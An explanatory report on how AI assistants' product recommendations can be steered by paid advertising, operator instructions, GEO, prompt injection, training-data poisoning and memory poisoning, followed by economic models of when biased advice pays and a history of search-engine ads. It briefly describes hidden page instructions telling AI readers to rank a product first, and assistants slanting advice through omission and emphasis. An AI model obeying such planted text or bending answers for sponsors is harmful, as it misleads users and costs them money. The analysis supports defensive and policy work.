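# Advertising and outside manipulation in AI assistants: who controls what they recommend

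## Who can influence what an AI assistant says

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude answer questions in conversation. Each combines web search and other software with a large language model, a program that has learned to produce text by training on a vast body of writing. People use them for facts, help with work and advice on what to buy. In 2025, roughly 2% of ChatGPT conversations sought recommendations for products or services. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026) takes this figure from the largest published measurement of how people use ChatGPT.

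The provider and outsiders with something to sell both have a reason to steer an AI assistant's advice. The provider, the company that runs the assistant and earns its revenue, can sell advertising or take commissions. Outsiders can plant content, instructions or software where the assistant will read them, or alter a model that anyone can download. An assistant's persuasion channel is the set of points where either party can change what it recommends or how it words the recommendation.

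### One request, six points of entry

Take a person who asks an assistant for a good vacuum cleaner under $300. The reply names three machines and prefers one of them. Someone could have changed that preference at any of these points:

| Point of entry | Who can write there | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| Training: the text and human ratings from which the model learned | The provider; indirectly, anyone whose writing ends up in the training data | Nothing |
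| System prompt: standing instructions that the model reads before the user's message | The provider, and the operator, a business that builds a product on someone else's model | Usually nothing |
| Retrieval: web pages that the assistant fetches in order to answer | Anyone who publishes a page that the search finds | The few pages that the answer cites |
| Tool results: data from outside software, such as a shop's price search | Whoever makes or runs the tool | Sometimes the result, often only the answer |
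| Memory: notes that the assistant keeps from one conversation to the next | The assistant, from what the user tells it; outsiders who get text into a conversation | The notes, if the user opens the settings |
| The space beside the answer | Advertisers, through the provider | The ad and its label |

An assistant's answers can first be influenced during training, most of which the provider controls. Outsiders can also affect training, since a few hundred planted documents can be enough to create a hidden behaviour, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*. A provider could also contaminate its own training by accident. Wu and Bao (2025), in *Advertising in AI systems*, explain that if ads appear inside answers and users rate those answers, the ratings help to train the next model. That model may go on favouring the sponsor's product with no record that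 anyone paid for that preference.

OpenAI and operators can both give a model instructions that users may not know exist. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, calls OpenAI's instructions system messages and operators' instructions developer messages. A single line in either could put a particular brand at the top of every list of vacuums. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) commits the company to never intentionally using system messages to compromise objectivity in its own products, including ChatGPT.

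Retrieval gives more outsiders a chance to influence an assistant's answer than any other route. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues put 117 real shopping questions to OpenAI's and Google's systems, three times each. Through OpenAI's developer API, a search returned 37 pages on average, and the answer cited about three. The user sees those three, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell from these data whether the other 34 or so shaped the answer.

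A vacuum maker can try to get its product into that pile, and then into the answer, through generative engine optimization (GEO), which means writing or altering web content so that assistants retrieve, cite or recommend it. *Humanity's Last Choice* (2026) lists authoritative phrasing, added citations and smoother prose among the early techniques. Chen (2025) found in *Generative Engine Optimization* that AI search services strongly favour third-party coverage, far more than Google's ordinary search does, so the maker may get further by seeking coverage from reviewers than by applying these techniques to its own website.

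Prompt injection is a cruder method, in which a web page contains text that the assistant treats as an instruction. An example is a command for AI readers to rank a particular vacuum first, written in white on a white background. OpenAI's rules give text from web pages and tools no authority by default, so a model that followed them would ignore the command. But OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully follow the rules, and the security blog Educated Guesswork (2026) says that nobody knows how to secure AI agents completely.

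The tools an assistant uses can also limit what it recommends. Assistants increasingly call tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for using outside software and reading what it returns. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, argue that the choice of tool can matter more than anything that happens afterwards. If an assistant searches only one retailer's catalogue, it cannot consider any vacuum that the retailer does not stock, whereas a search engine that demotes a rival still shows it on the page.

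Memory lets a single manipulation affect later conversations. Assistants store users' preferences, details of past projects and explicit rules, and Microsoft (2026) reported that outsiders have already tried to add entries of their own. The assistant would treat a planted note praising one brand as the user's own wish, and could act on it months later when the user asks about vacuums. Most assistants let users view and delete these notes, but that helps only people who suspect something, and Microsoft doubts that they would know where to look.

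Advertisers can also use the space beside the answer. Wu and Bao use the term static advertisements for ads that look the same to every viewer and don't change the rest of the page. In a generative advertisement, sponsored text goes into the model's input and becomes part of the reply. In their example, a shopper asks for the best running shoes under $100, and a new company pays to have its shoe discussed among the established brands. Qiu and Mei found that, as of May 2026, the major documented ad systems, including the one in ChatGPT, placed labelled units apart from the organic answer, which is the part of a response that nobody has paid to place or shape. The space beside the answer is the only row of the table in which the user can normally see that someone paid.

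### Who authorized the steering

Sanctioned steering is influence that the provider or operator has sold or ordered, such as ads, commissions or instructions to favour a sponsor. Unsanctioned steering is influence by a third party that neither the provider nor the user agreed to. The distinction matters mainly because it identifies who can stop the practice. A provider can choose to stop selling ads, but it has to detect a planted instruction before it can do anything about it. Qiu and Mei distinguish paid advertising, a platform's favouring of its own products, and adversarial steering by third parties, and match these to disclosure rules, antitrust enforcement and platform security respectively. If a provider orders its assistant to promote the provider's own vacuum, the steering is sanctioned even though no outside money is involved. A provider that refuses all advertising can still have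 its assistant steered by instructions planted in the pages it reads.

Some cases don't fit this distinction neatly, such as an operator whose owner tells it to favour a sponsor. OpenAI gives a mild example, in which a shop called Acme instructs its assistant not to mention other stores and to steer customers towards Acme's own goods. If a customer asks for a competitor's product, the assistant should decline and offer something similar from Acme. A customer on Acme's website expects this. But an app that presents itself as an independent adviser on vacuum cleaners could have a sponsor and give its assistant much the same instruction. The steering is sanctioned in both cases, but the app's user lacks the one clue that Acme's customer has, which is the shop's name. OpenAI allows operators broad latitude here, though some forms of intentional deception break its usage policies. Steering can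 therefore be sanctioned without being fair to the user, or even known to them.

Affiliate links, which carry a code that earns a commission for whoever supplied it, are harder to classify. Suppose the assistant calls a price-comparison tool, and the tool returns a link to the vacuum with the tool maker's code attached. If the provider negotiated that arrangement, the steering is sanctioned. If the tool's maker added the code without disclosing it, the steering is unsanctioned, even though the user chose to connect the tool, because the user agreed only to a price search. Neither definition fits if the tool's terms state the commission, the user accepts them and the provider has no part in it. In that case, it matters whether the commission changes the recommendation. Attaching a code after finding the cheapest seller does not change it, but sorting vacuums by commission does.

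The hardest example is a truthful product page that a manufacturer writes so that assistants will quote it. The page gives the machine's weight, noise level and dust capacity in short, plain sentences. Nobody at the provider specifically agreed to this manufacturer's influence, but the provider built an assistant that reads product pages, and an accurate page provides the information it needs. People who build GEO tools describe their work in different ways. Wu, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively*, rewrite pages so that AI search engines draw on them more while the answers stay useful. Yuan and Sun (2026), in *AgenticGEO*, define the field as "strategically manipulating source content", although they also say that their system improves the content.

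A workable test is whether the text would also be useful to a human reader. Accurate specifications would be, and they fall within what the provider invited. A hidden instruction would not be, nor would a string of words added to a product description only to change the ranking, a method that *Humanity's Last Choice* also lists. Text that passes the test may still do harm. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that this kind of optimization could favour sellers with the resources to do it. An assistant may then recommend the best-documented vacuum over a better one.

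### Two meanings of "open"

People call an assistant "open" in two unrelated senses. It may be open to outside content, meaning it reads text that its provider did not write. Or its model may be open-weight, meaning anyone can download, run and alter its parameters (the numbers that training produced).

Whether a model's weights are public and whether it reads outside content are separate questions. OpenAI does not release the weights of the models behind ChatGPT, yet ChatGPT reads whatever pages its search returns. A downloaded model on a laptop with no internet connection reads no web pages, but whoever trained or modified it may have made it favor one brand of vacuum. Educated Guesswork rates local models as somewhat safer overall, with the same reservation about untrusted trainers. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as summarized by the policy institute IISD, found that misuse is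 harder to prevent and trace when the weights are open.

A poisoned web page can affect every assistant that reads it until the search engine drops the page. An altered model affects only the people who run that copy, but it can affect every answer they get, and there may be no provider able to notice.

### What honesty to the user requires

Bending an answer means moving a recommendation away from what suits the user best, through the selection or order of options, the wording, or what is left out. Most ways of doing this leave every sentence true. Honesty to the user therefore requires avoiding misleading omissions and slanted emphasis as well as false statements, and disclosing interests.

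OpenAI's rules cover all four in some form. OpenAI tells its models to avoid both "lying by commission" and "lying by omission", which is deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding. It counts selective emphasis as a form of steering, and it forbids models to pursue goals covertly. The models also may not pursue revenue for OpenAI. If someone who is short of money and has light needs asks about an upgrade, the assistant should say that the free plan may well be enough. These rules have a large gap, though, because the rule against lying is a default that an operator can override with an explicit instruction.

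An answer can be accurate and still fail on the other criteria. Suppose vacuum A costs $279, while vacuum B costs $190 and did better in the same tests. The assistant recommends A, saying truthfully that it picks up pet hair well, has a two-year warranty and comes in under budget. But the reply omits B and does not disclose the commission that the provider earns on A. It also leads with pet hair, A's strong point, though the user never mentioned a pet. Wu and Bao doubt that tools built to catch misinformation will catch commercial content, because such content need not introduce falsehoods.

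Mentioning B would not necessarily repair the damage. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) presents an economic model of shopping through AI in which a shortlist can contain the buyer's best product and still lead to a worse purchase, because the other product on the list changes how the buyer compares price and quality. The result is theoretical and assumes a market of three products and an AI that knows each buyer's type perfectly, but it does show that including the best product is a weak defence of a shortlist.

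Assistants also differ in how they word recommendations. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found first-person preferences ("my pick") in 79% of the ChatGPT replies that named products, against 7% for Gemini and 2% for the AI summaries in Google's search results. The difference is a design choice, and nothing suggests that anyone paid for it. But a sponsor whose product appeared in ChatGPT's answer would often get something close to a personal endorsement.

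### From product mentions to preferences

Qiu and Mei sort commercial influence into four tiers according to what it acts on. They start from the probability that the assistant recommends a product x, or that the user selects it, given the user's preferences u and the context c, and define the influence of an intervention π as the change that it causes:

effect = P(x | do(π), u, c) − P(x | do(∅), u, c)

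The first term is the probability with the intervention, and the second is the probability without it. If the assistant would recommend vacuum A in 20 of 100 such conversations, and a sponsorship deal raises that to 35, the effect is 15 percentage points.

**Product mentions** are the first tier. The deal puts A's name into the answer, and a reader can at least see the name.

**Framing** instead influences which category of product the user considers. For example, the assistant tells the user that a modern flat calls for a cordless vacuum, and A's maker dominates that category. Suppose the assistant recommends A in 50% of conversations about cordless vacuums and 10% of other conversations. If 30% of conversations are about cordless vacuums, it recommends A in 22% of all conversations. If framing raises that share to 60%, it recommends A in 34%, even though nobody has changed what it says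 about A.

**Redirection**, the third tier, changes what the user does next. For example, the assistant might offer to check the price at one shop, or suggest a follow-up question that leads to A. The advice can be accurate and balanced even when someone has paid for the next step the assistant suggests.

The fourth is **preference shaping**, in which the assistant treats one brand as the standard of quality over months of conversations, until the user asks for it by name.

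The later tiers are harder to notice because they leave less and less visible evidence. A product name can be labeled, but framing cannot be located in any particular sentence, and an omitted alternative leaves no trace in the text. To detect framing, an auditor needs to know what the assistant would have said without the intervention, and that answer varies from one run to the next. When Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues asked ChatGPT the same question twice, on average only 18% of the products named in either answer appeared in both. (The true overlap is somewhat higher, because they counted "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" as different products.) One odd recommendation therefore does not prove that anyone intervened. Detecting redirection also requires evidence that the user would not have gone to that shop anyway. Preference shaping shows up only in studies that follow people over time,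 and by then users feel that the preference is their own.

The ordering is approximate. Qiu and Mei note that a branded object in a generated image may be harder to spot than a slanted paragraph, and one reply can combine several tiers, with only the product mention easy to catch. There is also less evidence for the later tiers, and most of it only demonstrates that such steering is feasible. There is little direct evidence of commercially motivated preference shaping in deployed products. The case for taking it seriously rests on related experiments, in which conversations with language models shifted people's political opinions and weakened their belief in conspiracy theories.

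## When it pays a provider to bend an answer

A provider that slants its advice for money earns a little on each answer but risks losing the user. Slanting through framing or omission is hard for users to notice, so the risk may be small. A simple calculation shows how small it must be for slanted advice to earn the provider more than honest advice.

### The bending condition

Take again the person who wants a vacuum cleaner for under $300. The maker of vacuum A offers the provider a commission of c dollars per sale. If the assistant bends its answer towards A, the chance that the user buys A rises by Δ, so bending brings in Δ × c on average. But the user notices with probability d. A share λ of the users who notice leave, and each of them costs the provider V, the profit it would have made from that user in future. Bending therefore pays when

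Δc > dλV

Suppose, with invented numbers, that bending an answer raises the chance of a sale by 35 percentage points and the provider earns a $5 commission on each sale. The expected gain is 0.35 × $5 = $1.75 per answer. Suppose also that a fifth of the users who notice leave, and each departure costs the provider $60. If one user in ten notices, the expected loss is 0.1 × 0.2 × $60 = $1.20, so the provider comes out 55 cents ahead. If one in five notices, the loss doubles to $2.40, and an honest answer earns the provider more. Bending stops being profitable when about 15% of users notice.

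The sponsor can also raise its offer. When one user in five notices, any commission above $6.86 makes bending the answer profitable again. Above about $34 (12% of the price of a $279 vacuum), bending it would be profitable even if every user noticed, because four fifths of them would stay anyway.

The condition leaves out what the user loses. Suppose the assistant wins over people who would otherwise have bought vacuum B, the better machine that costs $89 less. Each of them overpays by $89, so the provider costs users about $31 per bent answer (0.35 × $89) in order to earn $1.75.

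For a general-purpose assistant, λ is probably low. Few ChatGPT conversations are about what to buy, so someone who notices a slanted answer about vacuums still has other reasons to keep using it. *A Model of Biased Intermediation* (De Cornière and Taylor, 2019) makes a similar point about Google, which owns a competing service in only a few of the markets that people search. Because the average bias is small, users may keep following its results even if they know that some are slanted.

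The condition also counts only users who notice a bent answer on their own, but a journalist or an auditor can tell everybody. Suppose a provider with 10 million users bends a million answers a year, and each year there is a 10% chance that someone exposes the practice and 2% of all users leave. That adds an expected loss of $1.2 million a year, or $1.20 per bent answer. If one user in ten also notices privately, the total expected loss is $2.40 per bent answer, and bending no longer pays. Outside audits can therefore change a provider's behaviour even if users get no better at noticing bent answers themselves, as long as enough of them hear the news and care about it.

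### Why a provider may defend too little

Suppose A's maker pays nobody and instead plants a hidden instruction on a web page. The provider earns no commission from this unsanctioned steering but still risks losing the user, so preventing one steered answer is worth dλV to the provider, or $1.20 if one user in ten notices. Preventing it is worth about $31 to the user.

A defence that costs $3 for each steered answer it prevents would be well worth the money to users but would lose the provider money. Real defences have to run on every answer, so the amounts per answer are smaller, but the ratio of the user's benefit to the provider's stays the same. If outsiders steer one answer in a thousand and a filter stops 80% of those attempts, the filter is worth about a tenth of a cent per answer to the provider and 2.5 cents to the user.

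So when steering is hard to notice, reputation gives a provider little reason to limit its own bias and just as little to stop others from biasing its answers.

The values of d and λ may differ between the two cases. Users may forgive a provider that an outsider deceived, which would lower λ. A clumsy injection may be easier to spot than a slant by the company that controls the model, which would raise d. A provider also has much more reason to stop attacks that do damage a user can hardly miss, such as making an agent spend money. The gap is widest for steering that makes a recommendation only somewhat worse.

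### What selling ads changes

A provider that sells ads has an extra reason to block outside manipulation, because a vacuum maker that can get into the answer by doctoring web pages has less need to buy an ad beside it. If one in ten blocked sellers then spends $5 on an ad (another invented figure), each block brings in another 50 cents on average. That raises the value of a block from $1.20 to $1.70, which is still far below $31.

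This motive gives a provider no reason to block a fraudster whom its ad system would reject anyway, since doing so brings in no ad revenue. It might also lead a provider to police honest optimization as strictly as the dishonest kind, because an accurate product page that assistants often quote also saves its maker the price of an ad.

Ads can also lead a provider to make its organic answers worse. A provider may promise answer independence, meaning that its ads do not affect the text of its answers, and may give advertisers no access to the model, but it still decides how good the answers should be. If an answer names the best vacuum, its price and the cheapest shop, the user has little reason to click on the ad below.

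Suppose 4% of users click after a complete answer and 7% click after a vaguer one, and each click earns $2. The vaguer answer brings in an average of 6 cents more per user. If each user is worth $60 to the provider, the vaguer answer is more profitable as long as it drives away fewer than one extra user in a thousand. A provider can end up favoring vaguer answers without anyone intending it. If it tests two versions of its assistant for a month and keeps the one that earned more, it will pick the vaguer one unless the test runs long enough to capture the loss of users.

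Hagiu and Jullien (2011), in *Why Do Intermediaries Divert Search?*, analyse this kind of trade-off for an intermediary through which consumers look for stores. They define search diversion as inducing consumers to search more than they would like. An intermediary may do this to earn more from each visit, even though it gets fewer visits, or to influence stores' decisions, such as the prices they set. In an early draft, *Designing a Two-Sided Platform*, they measure the quality of search by the probability that a consumer finds their favourite store at the first attempt. The intermediary is more likely to lower that probability when it earns more from the lesser-known store than from the popular one.

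An assistant in that position would mention an obscure vacuum that earns the provider a commission before the well-known one the user wanted. The user may still buy the well-known one and lose only some time. This kind of diversion is hard to detect because the purchase itself looks fine.

### How far commissions distort advice

Commissions may do less damage than the bending condition suggests if rival sellers both pay them. Inderst and Ottaviani (2011), in *Competition through Commissions and Kickbacks*, model an adviser who knows more than the customer about which of two products, A or B, suits that customer. The makers pay the adviser commissions of f_A and f_B per sale. The adviser is also worse off by w if the customer buys the wrong product, whether because of a fine, a lost reputation or a conscience. If q is the probability that A is the better match, the adviser recommends A when

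q ≥ 1/2 − (f_A − f_B) / 2w

If w is $20, A's maker pays $10 and B's maker pays $4, the adviser recommends A whenever there is at least a 35% chance that it suits the customer. If both makers pay $10, the threshold goes back to 50% and the advice is as good as it would be without commissions. Inderst and Ottaviani prove that the two commissions end up equal if the makers have the same costs, however little the adviser cares about the customer. Commissions are higher, though, when the adviser cares less.

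For an AI provider, the closest equivalent to w is dλV. Detection and punishment are both certain in one version of the model, where an adviser loses the licence and all future commissions whenever a customer turns out to have bought the wrong product. The provider in the vacuum example risks only $1.20. If customers always followed the advice, as they do in this model, a sponsor could buy every recommendation by outbidding its rival by $1.20.

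A maker with lower costs can afford a higher commission, so the adviser recommends its product more often. Inderst and Ottaviani consider this beneficial up to a point, because the economy gains when more people buy the product that is cheaper to make. In their best-known result, disclosing commissions lowers what both makers offer, because customers who see a high commission trust the advice less and will pay less for the product. But the lower-cost maker cuts its commission by more and loses sales. Disclosure therefore reduces efficiency if the adviser already cares a lot about suitability, and raises it if the adviser cares little. Kellogg Insight's *Commissions, Kickbacks, and Consumers* similarly quotes the view that "disclosure is actually good policy" where a broker's future reputation does not matter.

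By that standard, the theory favours disclosure for an assistant whose users rarely notice bias. But two of the model's assumptions matter a great deal. The first is that customers see the commissions and correctly work out how much they bias the advice, which nobody can do from a label that only reads "sponsored". The second is that the makers charge customers everything the recommended product is worth to them on average, so customers break even with or without disclosure. "Efficiency" here is the total gain to everyone, so a policy can raise it without making buyers better off.

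Equal commissions can also cost buyers money without distorting the advice. De Cornière and Taylor describe a related model by other economists in which sellers all pay the same commission. This keeps the intermediary unbiased, but the sellers pass the cost on in their prices.

Armstrong and Zhou (2011), in *Paying for prominence*, are less optimistic about what a high commission signals. In one of their models, sellers compete through commissions, and a salesman promotes the product with the highest one, steering uninformed customers towards the more expensive product. In another, sellers advertise their prices on a comparison website and consumers look at the cheapest offer first. Competition for first place then pushes prices down, especially when searching is harder for consumers. An assistant that ranks vacuums by commission would therefore tend to raise their prices, while one that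 ranks equally suitable vacuums by price would tend to lower them.

### When bias can help consumers

De Cornière and Taylor argue that earlier models of paid advice, including those of Inderst and Ottaviani and of Armstrong and Zhou, cover only half of the possible cases. They consider an intermediary that owns one of two competing sellers. Some consumers know the market, and the rest rely on the intermediary. It could match each of the consumers who rely on it to the right seller, but it sends those who are nearly indifferent between the two to the seller it owns.

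The favoured seller now has more captive customers, so it wants to earn more from each of them. If the best way to do that is to raise the price, bias always hurts consumers, because more of them go to the wrong seller and they get a worse deal there. De Cornière and Taylor call this case conflict. If the best way is to improve the product, customers get a better deal, which they call congruence. For example, a free website funded by advertising can earn more by improving its content, since better content attracts more readers and advertisers will pay more to appear beside it. Bias still sends some people to the wrong site, but it also gives that site a reason to improve.

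Congruent payoffs alone don't guarantee that consumers gain from bias, because the improvement also has to outweigh the bad matches. In the version where sellers choose both price and quality, the outcome depends on the cost of raising quality multiplied by how different the two products are. The model gives sensible results when this number is above 1/3, and payoffs are congruent when it is below 1/2. According to the paper's equilibrium formulas, bias benefits consumers only in a narrow range, from 1/3 to at most 2/5.

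Shopping advice is probably not a case of congruence. De Cornière and Taylor treat price comparison websites as a case of conflict because sellers there compete mostly on price. An assistant that recommends vacuum cleaners is much like those websites. Congruence is more plausible when a provider steers people to its own free map or calendar.

The effect of each remedy also depends on this distinction. If a regulator forces the intermediary to reveal how biased it is, the intermediary becomes less biased under conflict, but some bias survives because consumers still learn something useful from a slightly slanted recommendation. Under congruence it can remain as biased as before, and people still follow its advice because the favoured product is better. Forcing the intermediary to sell off its own seller helps consumers under conflict and hurts them under congruence. Requiring it to recommend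 both sellers with equal frequency hurts consumers in either case, because the sellers then compete only for the customers who do not need advice.

De Cornière and Taylor therefore view disclosure more favourably than Inderst and Ottaviani do for markets where sellers compete on price, in large part because the two models make different assumptions about the sellers. In Inderst and Ottaviani's model, the lower-cost seller should win more recommendations, but disclosure limits how many it gets. De Cornière and Taylor's two sellers start out equal, so under conflict disclosure cannot cause this loss.

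### Who gains when ads fund the service

None of these models asks what the money pays for. Advertising can finance a better assistant for people who would not buy a subscription, and Ji, Xu and Feng (2026), in *Monetizing Intelligence*, work out who benefits. They model a single provider that offers a menu of plans, each with a quality q, an ad load α between 0 (none) and 1 (the maximum), and a price T. Users differ in how much they value quality, from θ = 0 to θ = 1, and the satisfaction they get from a plan is

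θ × q × (1 − δα) − T

Here δ is the share of the assistant's usefulness that a full load of ads destroys by slanting the advice, weakening trust or making people share less about themselves. Higher quality costs more to provide, but it also makes each ad more valuable. Each unit of quality adds k in ad revenue at a full ad load (the paper calls k λ).

If the provider may only sell subscriptions, the less keen half of users get nothing useful. Many of them would pay something for a basic plan, but a decent basic plan would tempt premium subscribers to switch down, and the provider would lose more from those subscribers than it earned from the new ones. Ad revenue can tip that balance. The authors illustrate their results with δ = 0.6 and k = 0.2, plus a modest amount of ad revenue that does not depend on quality. At those values the menu works out as follows:

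| Users, from least to most keen on quality | Ad load | Compared with subscriptions only |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom 25% | Full | No useful service in either case |
| 25% to 67% | Full | Better off; those below 50% get useful service for the first time |
| 67% to 85% | Partial | Worse off, with lower quality |
| Top 15% | None | Worse off, with the same service at a higher price |

Premium subscribers lose even though they see no ads. The provider can charge them only so much before they switch to a cheaper plan. Ads make the middle plans worse, so switching is less attractive and the provider can raise the premium price. The paper's formulas imply that the keenest subscriber pays about 5% more for an unchanged plan, and that the ad-free group's losses alone are more than twice the gains of everyone who benefits. So at these values, advertising widens access but leaves users as a whole worse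 off. Total welfare still rises because it includes the provider's profit.

A limit on ads can improve matters, though not always. Ji and colleagues give an example with much more harmful ads (δ = 0.9) and a stronger link between quality and ad revenue (k = 0.5). Total consumer surplus, the benefit to users after they have paid, is then:

| Rule on advertising | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|
| No limit | 0.0316 |
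| Ad load capped at 78% | 0.0490 |
| Complete ban | 0.0417 |

Without a limit, a full load of ads leaves the cheapest plans with only a tenth of the assistant's usefulness. Capping ads at 78% of a full load leaves them with about 30%. This makes those plans more attractive, so the provider has to treat its premium subscribers better to keep them from switching to a cheaper plan. A ban would help the users in the middle more, but it would also remove the money that pays for useful service on the cheapest plans. The moderate cap keeps most of that money.

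The example depends on ads doing a great deal of harm. At the milder values in the first table, tightening the limit slightly would make users worse off in total, because some would lose their service, but the formulas imply that a complete ban would make them better off. Even in the favourable example, a very strict cap leaves users worse off than a ban does. Knowing that "moderate caps can help" is therefore not enough for a regulator to decide where to set one.

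The case for ad-funded access depends on k being positive, meaning that better answers make ads more valuable. If k were zero, advertising would bring no useful service to anyone in the bottom half. But a complete answer may leave the user no reason to click. Both effects may exist, since an assistant that understands the request can choose a more relevant ad and also make that ad unnecessary. Ji and colleagues note that Google and Microsoft use the content of conversations to match ads, but acknowledge that this does not prove that better service raises ad revenue.

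The model also leaves out hidden steering. It assumes that users know the quality and ad load of every plan before they choose, so any harm immediately forces the provider to lower prices or lose customers. This amounts to setting detection at 100%. But in an experiment with 179 people that the paper cites, participants struggled to identify ads in a chatbot's replies. If users underestimate the harm, a provider would show more ads than the model predicts, and the losses in the table would probably be larger.

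As cheaper computing lowers the cost of quality, the provider in the model offers better service, shows some users fewer ads and moves more users to ad-free plans. Its ad revenue can still grow. In one numerical example, halving the cost of quality raises ad revenue by about 3.6%, although nobody sees more ads.

### Competition, switching costs and subscriptions

Competition between assistants has two opposing effects on the bending condition. Users who have a good alternative are more likely to leave, so λ rises. But competition also reduces what the provider can earn from each user, so V falls. If λ doubles to 0.4 while V drops from $60 to $24, λV falls from $12 to $9.60, and the provider has less to lose. Inderst and Ottaviani find the same danger among human advisers, who put less weight on future profits when they expect competition to intensify, and this pushes commissions up. They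 cite the British pension market, where liberalization at the end of the 1980s led to higher commissions. Allegations of serious mis-selling followed in the 1990s, though there were other causes too.

The other models cover competition between assistants less fully. Hagiu and Jullien assumed a monopoly platform in their 2011 paper, and de Cornière and Taylor's market has only one intermediary. De Cornière and Taylor do show that fierce competition between *sellers* makes congruence more likely, because a better offer then wins many customers and investing in quality is profitable. Ji and colleagues approximate competition by having the provider put some weight on users' interests. Under this assumption, ad-free subscribers are still worse off than in a market without ads, and it becomes harder to guarantee that all users with a full ad load gain. The approximation leaves out rivals who undercut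 each other and users who keep several assistants.

Switching costs are easier to assess, because they mostly work against the user. An assistant that has stored a year of someone's preferences and projects is a nuisance to replace. If that halves λ from 0.2 to 0.1, bending is profitable until 29% of users notice, instead of 15%, and the provider's reason to defend against outsiders also halves. Lock-in would also weaken the discipline in the theoretical models. Inderst and Ottaviani's adviser loses everything after one bad sale, which would no longer hold if customers found it hard to leave. De Cornière and Taylor's consumers can freely ignore a recommendation and buy the other product. Ji and colleagues assume that the provider sticks to the menu it announced, but a provider whose users find it hard to leave could add more ads later.

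Subscriptions raise V. If a subscriber were worth $200 instead of $60 and one user in ten noticed the bending, the expected loss would be $4, well above the $1.75 gain. Bending would pay only if fewer than about 4% noticed. The provider would also have more reason to defend that user against outsiders. In a later paper, *Strategic Search Diversion, Product Affiliation, and Platform Competition*, Hagiu and Jullien similarly conclude that platforms that charge users for access have weaker incentives to divert their search. Some incentive remains, since a provider can charge a monthly fee and also take commissions. An ad-free plan does remove the reason to write vaguer answers to get clicks. But its price still depends on how good the plans with ads are, as Ji and colleagues found, so a provider can charge subscribers more if it lets those plans get worse.

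## What search engines show about paid and manipulated results

Since the 1990s, search engines have sold places on the results page, and outsiders have used tricks to climb the unpaid results. There is now data on things that the models of paid advice have to assume, such as how many users notice a paid result and what an engine loses when its results get worse.

### Early engines that sold their results

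In 1998, Brin and Page described a prototype of Google in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*. In an appendix, they predicted that ad-funded search engines would be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers." One of the prototype's top results for "cellular phone" was a study of how phone calls distract drivers. They wrote that a search engine that took money for phone ads would have difficulty justifying that result to its advertisers.

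Before Google had sold any ads, Brin and Page saw the conflict between giving complete answers and getting ad clicks. They also described a major search engine that did not return a large airline's homepage when someone searched for the airline's name. The airline had bought an expensive ad on that search. A better engine would have made the ad unnecessary and might have lost that revenue.

Some search engines sold places in their results. Brin and Page cite reports that OpenText let companies buy the top listing for particular searches. Users could not tell who had paid, an uproar followed, and OpenText did not last as a search engine. GoTo.com, launched in 1998, also sold its top places, but it auctioned them openly and showed the price per click next to each listing. It later renamed itself Overture, and Yahoo bought it in 2003 for about $1.6 billion.

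Brin and Page expected the market to tolerate subtler bias, such as slightly raising friendly companies in the ranking and slightly lowering their competitors. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for similar conduct. It found that Google put its own price-comparison service at or near the top of the page and demoted rival services, so that even the highest-ranked rival appeared on page four on average. According to the Commission, this began in Germany and the UK in 2008, so it went on for nine years even though rivals were losing traffic and had good reason to complain. The EU's highest court upheld the fine in 2024.

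### Whether users can tell ads from results

In 2001 the consumer group Commercial Alert complained to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that several search engines were presenting paid listings as ordinary results. FTC staff replied in 2002 that engines might be deceiving consumers unless they set paid results apart with clear and conspicuous disclosures. According to Mondaq's *Distinguishing Advertising From Search Results*, the FTC thought many engines followed this advice at first but that compliance later declined.

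The FTC (2013) therefore wrote again to seven general search engines (including Google and Bing) and 17 specialized ones for shopping, travel and local business. Its staff now counted any ranking based even partly on payment as advertising. They asked for stronger shading or borders around ads, and for labels that were explicit, large enough to notice and close to the ad.

Marketing Dive reported that the FTC cited a survey in which nearly half of searchers did not recognize that the top results were ads. The survey came from SEOBook, a company in the search optimization business, but other evidence supports its finding. *Search Engine Users* (Fallows, 2005), a survey for the Pew Research Center, found that 62% of American searchers did not know that engines showed both paid and unpaid results. Only 18% said they could always tell which was which.

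People may misjudge their own skill, so tests are more informative than surveys. In one test, a representative sample of 1,000 German internet users had to mark the ads and the organic results on screenshots of results pages. Only 1.3% marked everything correctly. A single mistake meant failure, but even on the easiest screenshot no more than 35% got everything right. People who could not tell ads from organic results chose ads about twice as often as people who could.

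That last finding does not prove that confusion causes clicks, because people who overlook labels may differ in other ways. Edelman and Gilchrist (2012) addressed this problem in *Advertising disclosures* by assigning labels at random. Participants in their online experiment saw either one of the usual labels, "Sponsored links" or "Ads", or the clearer "Paid Advertisements". Those who saw "Paid Advertisements" clicked 25% fewer ads than those who saw "Sponsored links" and 27% fewer than those who saw "Ads". The effect was strongest in commercial searches and among people with little education or online experience.

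Ad clicks fell by about a quarter under the blunter label, but the share that had come from people who did not know they were clicking on ads could be different. It could be lower, because the new wording may have put some people off ads they had recognized and would have found useful, or higher, because some people surely overlooked the new label too. If prices per click stayed the same, a plain label would cost an engine about a quarter of its ad revenue.

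Sahni and Nair looked for deception in what people did after they saw an ad. In an experiment with more than 200,000 users of a mobile restaurant-search app, they varied how clearly sponsored listings were marked as ads. The advertisers gained mainly from people who saw the ad, kept searching and later tapped the same restaurant's ordinary listing. If the ads had worked by trickery, the gains would have come from people who tapped a sponsored listing by mistake and went on to choose that restaurant. Sahni and Nair conclude that clear disclosure is in the interest of the platform and its advertisers as well as the regulator.

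These two experiments conflict less than they seem to, because Edelman and Gilchrist counted clicks, and a mistaken click is easy to undo. Someone who opens a restaurant's page by mistake can read the menu and reviews, then go back. A vague label can therefore bring in many extra clicks but few extra customers, as long as people can easily check what they clicked on and compare it with alternatives.

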